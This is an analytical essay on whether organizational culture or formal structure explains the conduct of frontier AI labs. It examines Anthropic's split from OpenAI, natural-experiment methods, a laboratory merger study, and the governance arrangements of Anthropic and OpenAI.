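# Culture versus structure at frontier AI labs: what the Anthropic split, the Google DeepMind merger and the OpenAI staff letter can show

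## Culture, structure and what a natural experiment requires

Organizational culture means the beliefs, norms and habits that members of an organization share and pass on to newcomers. Structure means ownership, pay, formal authority, rules, resources and outside competition, which determine what people can gain and what they may do. Workplace researchers have long disagreed about whether culture affects behavior independently or only reflects structure. The disagreement has spread to frontier AI labs, the companies leading artificial intelligence research, because some of them cite their culture as a reason to trust them with a dangerous technology. The beliefs of a lab's staff matter a good deal if culture has an independent effect, but otherwise an outsider learns more from the lab's list of shareholders and its contracts for computing power.

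Three labs, and one event in the history of each, come up again and again in this argument.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. OpenAI is still privately held; EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gave OpenAI's latest valuation target as $1.25 trillion.

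Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher, left at the end of 2020 along with several colleagues. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026).

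Google created Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, in April 2023 by merging Google Brain, a group started inside the company, with DeepMind, a London firm it had bought in 2014.

A fourth case dates from 2026, when the Pentagon put much the same demand to several labs.

### Telling the two apart

The definitions are only useful if culture and structure could each change while the other stayed the same. Suppose an owner replaced every employee overnight with an equally skilled stranger but kept the same contracts, reporting lines and budgets. Any conduct that continued would come from structure. Now suppose the staff stayed but had a new owner and a new pay scheme. Any conduct that continued would then come from culture, at least for a while. Neither change happens in pure form, though a takeover can come fairly close to the second.

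Weber and Camerer's *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003) found that most scholarly definitions of culture describe a shared understanding that grows out of joint experience and lets people coordinate without spelling everything out. The paper also cites the economist Jacques Crémer, who defined culture as the knowledge that many employees share but the population they come from does not. By that definition, if an AI lab recruits from a group of people who already worry about AI, their worry counts as part of the lab's culture relative to the general public, but not relative to that group.

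Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, defines culture differently. In *The use and abuse of culture*, Hopkins (2018) defined it as "the way we do things around here" and insisted that practices are the culture rather than something that leads to it. He preferred this definition because managers can see and change practices, which is hard to do with values. He also stressed that culture belongs to groups, so the same worker may be careful inside the factory gate and reckless an hour later at the hang-gliding club. But his definition makes the two swaps harder to run, because a railway's practice of punctuality consists partly of structure, such as supervisors, targets and fines. For comparing labs, it is safer to keep beliefs and habits separate from supervisors, targets and fines.

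One part of structure, risk governance, has a fairly exact definition. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the rules and procedures that determine decision-making, responsibilities, authority and accountability. Structure also includes pay, ownership, access to compute (the chips and data-center time needed to train and run AI models) and pressure from rivals.

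Culture and structure are hard to separate even with careful definitions, because each produces the other. Leaders choose pay schemes and rules, so structure can begin as belief. A founder with strong views about safety, for example, may cap what investors can earn or give people without shares a say over who sits on the board. These unusual terms put off applicants who mainly want money and attract those who share the founder's views, and the new recruits then defend the rules. After a few years, observing the company at a single point in time cannot show which came first. Only a change in one while the other stays the same could show that.

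### Two positions, and one in between

Dario Amodei has stated the culture position plainly. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) dates to February 2026, he estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. The company then had 2,500 people, too many for him to follow every model and product. So every two weeks he spent an hour with the whole staff, speaking from a three- or four-page document about strategy and the outside world and taking questions. He argued that other AI companies had begun to suffer from "decoherence and people fighting each other" as they grew, while Anthropic had held together because its people trusted one another's motives.

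A chief executive has an incentive to say this, and Amodei offered no measurements. The same answer also contains a rival explanation, since he said "we try to hire people that we trust", and a company that hires trusting, like-minded people will look harmonious regardless of what its chief executive tells them every two weeks. Nor did he present culture as all-powerful. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his admission in the same interview that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

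Hopkins argues the opposite. His 2019 book opens with the claim that culture is "determined to a large extent by its organisational structure", a line quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019). His main example is a railway in New South Wales whose drivers cared so much about running on time that they would speed. Investigators named this culture as one cause of the Glenbrook train crash. Hopkins traced it to the way the railway monitored and punished lateness. Staff compiled punctuality figures twice a day for top management, supervisors interrogated late drivers, and in extreme cases a driver could be fined or suspended for a day. He also described how Shell ordered a vessel from a Korean shipyard with a high death rate. The contract required the yard to sack the senior manager of any area where a worker died. He reported that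 behavior in the yard changed immediately after the first sacking.

These stories come from a talk and include no figures and no second shipyard for comparison. They do show that a sanction can change conduct quickly. Hopkins argued that beliefs then follow, and gave seat belts as an example. People buckled up to avoid fines and later came to think it unsafe not to. But he also held that culture changes quickly if the people at the top "mean it", so his account still depends on the beliefs of whoever decides what to measure and punish. Robert Long, a critic of the safety profession, rejected Hopkins's thesis on the blog SafetyRisk, arguing that organizing is itself part of culture and cannot drive it.

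Hopkins answered this by tracing the causes back to outside the company. Leaders set up structures that reflect their priorities, and those priorities may depend on regulators, public opinion, shareholders and markets. The strongest claim about AI labs also places the causes outside the company. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), The Nonlinear Library's audio version of an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier.

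1. A lab that wants influence over AI has to build models near the frontier, since otherwise it loses its technical insight, its best staff and its investors.
2. Staying there takes sums that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can supply.
3. Such backers will not spend billions on a lab that might shelve a finished model for altruistic reasons, when they could fund a less scrupulous lab instead.
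4. So even a lab founded for the sake of safety must behave as if profit came first, or lose its compute to one that does.
5. Unusual boards and voluntary safety policies therefore last only until they cost real money.

As evidence, the post cites Microsoft's readiness to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023, Anthropic's release of models that arguably pushed the frontier despite reported private assurances that it would not, and DeepMind's absorption into Google.

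Later evidence supports the second step. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter, and the company still went to the stock market for more money. The third step is the weak one. Backers need to expect a good return, not the highest possible return, so a lab that earns plenty may have room to give up some profit. The argument depends on how much room, which the post does not measure. The post grants that safe products are often the profitable ones, so careful conduct proves little either way unless it reduces profit. But it also treats any safety arrangement that has survived as one that has not yet interfered with profit. On that reading, nothing a lab does could count against the argument.

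Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, take a position between the two. Drawing on studies of industrial disasters, they describe culture as "a permitting frame". Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the overruling holds depends on whether the organization has decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but the launch went ahead. If Kroll and colleagues are right, culture and structure each largely depend on the other to work, and there may be no good way to say what share of the result belongs to each. One can still ask what happens when somebody removes one of them.

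### What a natural experiment needs

Nobody can assign cultures to AI labs at random. The next best thing is a natural experiment, an event that nobody designed as a test but that changes one factor while leaving the others nearly constant, so researchers can see that factor's effect.

The textbook case concerns hamburgers. On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighboring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. Card and Krueger, in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before and after. Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The effect of increasing the minimum wage* (2021) describes the New Jersey restaurants as the treatment group, which received the change, and those in eastern Pennsylvania as the control group, which did not. The economists compared two changes:

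effect = (New Jersey after − New Jersey before) − (Pennsylvania after − Pennsylvania before)

This method is called difference-in-differences. The first subtraction removes whatever was always different about New Jersey, and the second removes changes common to both states, such as the seasonal rise and fall in restaurant work, which Card and Krueger said their method "differences out". Employment in New Jersey rose by 13 percent relative to Pennsylvania, although many economists would have predicted a fall. As a second check, Card and Krueger looked at New Jersey restaurants that already paid more than the new minimum and so were unaffected by the law. Employment there grew at the same rate as in Pennsylvania.

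The comparison depends on three conditions. First, the change must not be a result of the outcome. If New Jersey had raised wages because its restaurants were booming, the boom would be mistaken for an effect of the law. Second, there must be a comparison group whose outcomes would have followed the same trend if the change had not happened. Third, other factors must stay constant, or at least change equally in both groups.

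A confound is another factor that changed along with the one being studied and could explain the result instead. Company mergers have many. Weber and Camerer describe the merger of the carmakers Daimler-Benz and Chrysler, after which the share price fell by about half from its post-merger high and the once profitable Chrysler division began losing money. They attribute much of this to a clash between a formal German culture and a freewheeling American one. But the two sides also disagreed about pay scales and travel expenses, and the German side increasingly took control. These are differences of structure, and the case alone cannot separate their effects from those of culture.

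Selection, the sorting of different kinds of people into different organizations, can look like an effect of the organization. If a lab's researchers are cautious, the lab may have made them so, or cautious people may have applied there. Selection can also bias surveys of merged companies, which Weber and Camerer point out reach mainly the people who stayed. They add that employees of a successful merger may remember the two firms as more alike than they were.

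The AI labs meet none of these conditions well. People at the center of each episode chose the change, often because of how things were already going. The comparison groups are poor too. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the split changed both companies at once, as if the New Jersey law had also moved some of Pennsylvania's cooks across the border. The labs also watch and respond to one another, and some own stakes in others. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) lists Google among the cornerstone investors in Anthropic's share sale.

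### A merger in the laboratory

Weber and Camerer ran the kind of clean test that real mergers do not provide. Their "firms" were pairs of students at Carnegie Mellon University and the California Institute of Technology. Everyone had the same 16 photographs of office scenes. In each round, the experimenter pointed out eight of them, in a set order, to one student, the manager. The manager then had to describe them so that the other student, the employee, could pick out the same eight in the same order. Each student earned one dollar minus a third of a cent for every second the round took, with times rounded up to the next ten seconds. A 50-second round paid each of them about 83 cents, and a 130-second round about 57.

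The pairs played 20 rounds and swapped roles each time. At first the managers needed long descriptions. One pair began by describing a picture in several sentences about two men and a woman looking at charts on computer screens, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". This private shorthand was the culture, and it made the pairs faster. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

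The experimenters then merged the two pairs, picking one at random to take over the other. One member of the acquiring pair became the permanent manager, the other stayed on as an employee, and one student from the acquired pair joined as a second employee. The manager now described the pictures to both employees at once, for ten more rounds.

| Stage | Average time per round |
|---|---|
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 seconds |
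| First round after it | 130 seconds |
| First five rounds after it | 111 seconds |
| Last five rounds after it | 61 seconds |

All 11 merged firms were slower in their first five rounds than the pairs had been just before the merger. The existing employee slowed down as well as the new one, because the manager had to stop and explain. In one session the manager kept asking for the picture with the coffee mugs. The new employee knew it as the one with a cupboard in the back, and tried to check that they meant the same picture.

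This can count as an effect of culture because little else changed. The task, the pictures and the pay formula stayed the same. Nobody had an interest in seeing the merger fail, and no rival firm was trying to win. The students had signed up for experiments in general, so no one had joined a firm because they liked its vocabulary. Two differences remained, and Weber and Camerer ran further sessions to test whether they mattered. Merged firms had three members instead of two, so they had five groups of three play from the start, and these learned as fast as the pairs. The manager's role alternated before the merger and was fixed afterward, so they also ran sessions with a fixed manager throughout and got the same result.

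Two more findings from the experiment bear on real companies. Before the merger, the students bet money on how quickly the merged firm would complete its task. They guessed 69 seconds on average, but it took 86, and 33 of the 43 students were too optimistic. Afterwards, they blamed people for the trouble. Acquired employees rated their old partner's competence at 6.7 on a nine-point scale and their new manager's at 4.8, although the real difficulty was that they and the new manager had learned different words. People who lived through a real merger or split may make the same mistake in their testimony, blaming the other side's character for a difference in habits or circumstances.

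The experiment shows that culture can have an effect while structure stays fixed, but not how large the effect is in a company of thousands. The culture was a set of nicknames less than an afternoon old, and most of the damage had gone within ten rounds. The experiment also did not include a newcomer with no shorthand, so its results cannot distinguish a clash between two cultures from the lack of a shared one. Nor did it test values, since the students all wanted the same thing and differed only in how they described it. The quarrel over AI labs is about whether shared beliefs can hold people to a course that costs them money.

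### How much an event should count

Outside the laboratory the evidence is messier, but it still has some weight, and the likelihood ratio is a way to state how much. It is how probable an observation is if one explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if culture is the cause) ÷ P(observation if structure is the cause)

A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither explanation. The odds one should give to culture after the observation are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

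In an imaginary lab, the owner announces a sale to a rival, and 95 percent of the staff threaten to resign. The numbers in this example are invented. If the staff are acting on a shared belief in the lab's mission, the probability of a revolt on that scale might be 0.90. But the sale would also cancel their unpaid shares, and other firms are offering them jobs, so the probability might still be 0.80 if they cared only about money. Some of the employees had been paid out in full the year before and had nothing to lose from the sale, and they threatened to resign at the same rate as everyone else.

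| Invented observation | If culture is the cause | If structure is the cause | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of staff threaten to resign | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 |
| Staff with no money at stake do so at the same rate | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |

Someone who gave the culture explanation a 50 percent chance would raise that to about 53 percent after learning of the mass threat. Learning only about the paid-out employees would raise it to about 86 percent. The threat is more striking, because staff almost never rebel on that scale, but its rarity shows only that something unusual was going on at the lab, and both explanations already allow for that.

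The probabilities are judgments, and two careful people will choose different ones, but the method makes each of them write down a number for the explanation they dislike. It also gives little credit to the claim that any safety arrangement still standing has simply not cost enough yet to be abandoned. That claim allows every outcome, so it has to spread its probability across all of them and gains little when one occurs.

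Combining several episodes helps only a little. Three independent events with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each would have a combined ratio of about 1.4, which would move an undecided reader from 50 to 59 percent. But the three episodes at the AI labs are not independent, because they all involve some of the same people and the same race for compute.

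## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

People who were at OpenAI in 2020 still disagree about why Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left. Amodei says he had stopped trusting the company's leaders with a dangerous technology. Press reports in 2021 cited OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and reporting in 2026 described years of quarrels over power and credit. If the group left over safety rather than rank, the split would show people making some sacrifice to act on shared beliefs, not just an ordinary fight for control.

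### The quarrels of 2016 to 2018

The most detailed account is a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. Much of it therefore depends on what people from two rival companies remember several years later, although it also draws on a few documents from the time.

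In early 2016 Amodei was a researcher at Google and lived in San Francisco with housemates who included Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky ran a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do the most good and that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited. One day he argued that the makers of AI should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that the public should hear the boldest forecasts, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later came to see this exchange as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei joined OpenAI a few months later, so the disagreement can't have seemed so serious at the time.

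Amodei's first serious complaint was about how OpenAI treated its staff. In 2017 Elon Musk, then the lab's main funder, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to list every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. That fall Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei regarded the idea as close to treason and considered quitting.

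Musk left in early 2018 and Sam Altman took charge. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not run the lab, which Altman did. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did a bad job. If Hagey and Jin have this right, Amodei had reason to think that Altman made conflicting promises more than a year before Microsoft first invested.

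The next fight was over the language project. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. Brockman wanted to join the project. Amodei, then research director, firmly opposed this, and Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified that executives were using his preferences in their dispute. Altman and Brockman gave way. Hagey and Jin report no arguments about safety in this fight, although control of the project later meant control of OpenAI's most important technology.

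### Microsoft's billion and GPT-3

OpenAI changed its structure during these disputes. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company controlled by the original nonprofit. Investors and staff could earn returns up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their money, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's data centers.

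Amodei wanted to speed up the development of AI while holding back its adoption, according to Hao (2025) in the *Gods and Demons* chapter of *Empire of AI*. An earlier chapter describes how he applied this view to GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train the model. Some colleagues favored growing the models more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but not release the result immediately. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest version of GPT-2 a year earlier. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon began selling access to it.

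Amodei had pushed for the biggest model of all and had needed Microsoft's chips to train it, so the split was not between people who wanted to build large models and people who wanted to stop.

Amodei's rank was a recurring issue. In 2018 he was angry that Altman and Brockman had not told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. The next year he asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board in a November 2019 email that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman also wrote that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in."

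The peace lasted a few months before Altman called both Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela called the executive in, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said she told him, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her way. Altman, who had read the review in advance, called it "tough but fair." Daniela rebutted it point by point.

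This last quarrel could have been about safety as well as power. Fortune (2025) gives Daniela's former title as vice president of safety and policy. Someone in that job is supposed to create processes that slow other people down, and those people may well see the processes as bureaucracy. Hagey and Jin don't say which processes Brockman meant.

Toward the end of the year, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. According to Singh's *Anthropic*, Amodei and six colleagues celebrated their last day at OpenAI on a video call.

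### The reasons each side has given

OpenAI (2020) described the departure as friendly in its announcement of December 29, 2020. Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research." Altman said that he looked forward to working with them for years and that OpenAI's focus on safety research had never been stronger. Amodei had told the staff that both sides shared the goal of safe AGI. Mira Murati, who had led the launch of OpenAI's first commercial product, took on a new role covering research, products and partnerships.

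The friendliness is weak evidence, because companies rarely criticize departing executives and Amodei was still negotiating his exit that month or had only just finished. The remark about products and research is more useful because it came from the company he was leaving, before Anthropic existed as a competitor, and it fits what he was writing privately at the time.

The Microsoft explanation appeared five months later. Matuschak's page of research notes, *Anthropic AI*, quotes a Financial Times article of May 28, 2021, in which two people familiar with the split said it "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment. In a November 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said it was false that he left because of the deal, but granted that people at OpenAI had argued a lot about how to do it. He also denied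 that he had objected to selling AI as such, and pointed out that he had worked on the commercial launch of GPT-3.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Financial Times's sources placed the quarrel after the investment but did not say the investment caused it. Hao reports that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the deal and saw this, along with Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as a danger to humanity. Someone can accept a billion dollars' worth of computing and still object to how the chief executive negotiated it. The deal may also have mattered because OpenAI now had a paying partner and a product to sell, which strengthened the people who ran products and partnerships, whatever anyone believed about safety.

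Amodei's own explanations have become more personal over time. In a March 2022 interview that Matuschak also quotes, he said his group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling and safety inside a larger organization, and had decided that a company devoted entirely to that bet would be better. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he also cited a belief in scaling and a different vision on an Indian podcast. In another interview, reported by The Decoder, he said he had left over the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not over technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg,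 as Business Today reported, that there was no point in arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust.

By then Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for customers and investors, and Anthropic's staff privately described their brand as the "healthy alternative," according to Hagey and Jin. The claim that the founders left because OpenAI's leaders were dishonest helps that brand. But Amodei's distrust dates from his time at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that he and Sutskever each compiled memos about Altman's conduct while they worked there.

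Amodei's distrust of Altman was probably real, but it doesn't settle the question about culture. He could have distrusted Altman because Altman had broken promises to him about rank, because he thought such a person should not control AGI, or both. His conditions for staying also fit either motive. An ambitious executive would ask to report directly to the board, but so would someone who thought the chief executive was misleading the board about safety. His refusal to work with Brockman looks more personal, given how long the two had been quarrelling.

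### The memo on two kinds of company

During his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company tries to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. He put OpenAI in this group. A public-good company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities that AGI will bring. He wrote that the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

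"Public good" is a term from economics for something that people can use without paying and without using it up, such as a lighthouse. Private firms tend to supply too little of such goods. Published safety research is similar, because a lab that finds a way to make models safer pays the whole cost, while its rivals can read the paper for free. The money for the 75 percent therefore has to come from earnings on the other 25 percent or from investors who will accept a lower return.

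Hagey and Jin do not report what the percentages measure. If Amodei meant a share of the budget, staff or computing power, the mix would be a rule about resources, which is structure. If he meant the spirit in which people should make decisions, it would be closer to culture. In December 2020 it was still one man's idea of what a company should be for, and so neither culture nor structure. It could become culture if staff came to share it and taught it to newcomers, or structure if someone wrote it into budgets and contracts. If people who had never read the memo took over all the jobs at a 75/25 company, the ratio would survive only if a rule or a funder enforced it.

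Amodei used OpenAI as his example of a market company, even though a nonprofit controlled it and limited what investors could earn. On paper, it had stronger protections against the profit motive than almost any other technology company. He was evidently judging it by what its leaders did and wanted, and gave little weight to its legal form. That fits the view that culture matters more than charters. It also fits the view that structure matters more, since he may have concluded that Microsoft's money had more influence than the nonprofit's board.

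Anthropic became a public benefit corporation rather than copying OpenAI's legal form. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, with no set ratio between the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. No nonprofit owned the company. A founder might have seen no need for one because he trusted his colleagues' values, or because he wanted to own the company himself.

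### What the founders gave up and gained

The cost of leaving is the best reason to take the founders' beliefs seriously, but it is hard to establish. From 2019 OpenAI gave staff rights to a share of its capped profits. Neither the founders' holdings nor the terms on which they left are public. Daniela Amodei led the negotiations with their lawyers. Employees usually earn such rights gradually, often over four years, and lose the unearned part when they quit. On that schedule, somebody who received their first rights in spring 2019 would have earned less than half of them by December 2020. The rest would be worth a great deal at OpenAI's present valuation.

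They also gave up senior positions and, perhaps most painfully for people who believed in scaling, access to the supercomputer they had used to train GPT-3. Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

Much more is known about what they gained. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated their stakes from the ownership table in the filing. Each of the seven held between 232 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4 percent of the company. (The filing does not count Benjamin Mann, who has been there since the beginning, as a co-founder.) At the $58.90 a share that investors paid in the spring of 2026, each stake was worth about $14 billion. Shares were priced at $83 in the public offering that November (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per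 share*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

| Price per share | Dario Amodei's stake | All seven founders | Left to Amodei after giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (private round, spring 2026) | $14.2 billion | $99 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83 (public offering) | $20.0 billion | $140 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $97 (first day's close) | $23.3 billion | $163 billion | $4.7 billion |

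These figures include some stock options, which cost money to exercise, and leave out whatever the founders sold in the offering. The last column reflects each founder's pledge to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, as reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Money could have mattered to the founders in 2020 even though nobody could have counted on it, since a new lab with no product and far less computing power than OpenAI could easily have failed. Someone who gave Anthropic one chance in a thousand of reaching its 2026 offering price would have put the expected value of a founder's stake at about $20 million. Amodei, who was unusually confident about how far the technology would go, may have put the odds higher. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, although it leaves each founder very rich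 and is little evidence of whether they wanted to be in charge. The founders' stakes are also nearly equal, and Amodei's is slightly smaller than those of five of his co-founders, which would be surprising if he had left mainly to get the largest share.

### What the departure can show

The departure shows that the founders considered the disagreement serious. They left top jobs at the leading language-model lab, gave up the best equipment they had and probably some stock, and joined a company that might have failed.

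It is much harder to show that shared norms moved the founders to leave, partly because they chose when to go. Amodei already held strong views about safety in 2016 and considered quitting in 2017, but he stayed three more years. Part of what changed in that time was what he could get by leaving. By late 2020 he and his colleagues had built GPT-3, and investors had reason to back them. Funding for safety research linked to effective altruism was also growing. According to estimates Hao cites, it exceeded $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy had worked closely with Karnofsky's, also invested. If Amodei's beliefs stayed roughly constant while his prospects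 improved, the prospects may explain the timing better. But his grievances against Altman had also been accumulating, so the timing alone doesn't show why he left.

They also left as a group, which could reflect either a shared commitment to Amodei's ideas or personal loyalty to him. His circle at OpenAI included his sister Daniela, and Hagey and Jin report that it was nicknamed "the pandas," after the panda outfit he wore to her wedding. Four of the seven founders had co-written a 2020 paper on how language models improve with size. People also follow relatives, friends and admired bosses out of companies that have nothing to do with safety, so the group departure doesn't by itself show that the founders shared a culture.

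A better comparison would be with people who shared his concerns but were not close to him. Some of them joined OpenAI, including Jan Leike, a DeepMind safety researcher who arrived in early 2021 to lead its work on keeping AI systems under human control. Hao notes that the growing safety community replenished OpenAI's safety staff as well as supplying Anthropic's. Concern about AI risk was evidently not enough to make someone avoid OpenAI. It would also help to study people who left OpenAI and joined Anthropic but were not founders, because they gave up their jobs without getting a founder's stake, though they still received stock as early employees.

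Even with a complete record of motives, the split would not be a good natural experiment. People who already agreed with Amodei went to the new company, which also had different owners, less money and a different chief executive. Any of these could have caused later differences in how the two companies treated safety. If staff had been assigned at random and each company given equal money and computing power, such differences could have come only from chance or from what happened after the split.

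Amodei's testimony suggests that structure played a larger role in the split than the usual story about Anthropic's culture allows. He had a loyal group at OpenAI that shared his views, and he led the company's most important project, but he says that the people above him still decided how to govern the lab and when to release its models. He concluded that his group needed its own company. Anthropic's seven founders have since made sure that outside shareholders cannot overrule them. They jointly own a company that holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters. This share has no economic value, and its voting power does not shrink if the founders sell or donate stock. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98 percent of their own shares and still have a say in how its votes are cast. The main limit on the founders' power is the Long-Term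 Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

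## How Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved since the split

Anthropic's founders took OpenAI's methods and many of its concerns with them, which makes the two companies an obvious pair to compare. If Anthropic's norms have had their own effect since 2021, its conduct should differ from OpenAI's in ways that ownership, money and competition do not explain. That effect is hard to isolate because the companies also differ in ownership and money.

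### Who can overrule whom

Both labs are now public benefit corporations, and at each one a body charged with a mission appoints most or all of the directors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the members of such bodies "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and help decide how much profit to give up for the mission.

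OpenAI's recapitalization in 2025 turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The old nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation and appoints all its directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can block the company's plans.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Up to five trustees serve one-year terms. By April 2026 they had appointed four of the seven directors, including Daniela Amodei. That is 57 percent of the board, but an unpublished agreement with investors can require 61 percent for some decisions, so the trust's directors may need a fifth vote or the consent of a director investors chose. A supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without asking the trustees, a power Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. When they wrote, Anthropic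 had not published the size of the supermajority.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling body | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Its share of the company | 26 percent | None |
| Directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Directors' duty on safety matters | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, profit and other interests |
| What shareholders can do about it | Two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year | A supermajority can change or end the trust |

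From these rules alone, one would expect OpenAI to be the more cautious company, because its directors have a duty to put safety ahead of profit and the votes to do it. Anthropic's directors are allowed to make the same choice, but they can lose their seats for it.

Fried and Reiter doubt that strong guardians produce good results. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, then gave the partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel forever, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Altman, apparently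 in part over safety, but he returned within days. Nearly all the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers left later.

They suspect that the kill switch has spared Anthropic a similar collapse, since directors who can lose their seats will avoid a fight they can't win. But they also mention the company's youth and its particular leaders as possible explanations, and write, "We don't know why." Their evidence is two failures and one company that has not failed yet, so it can't separate those explanations.

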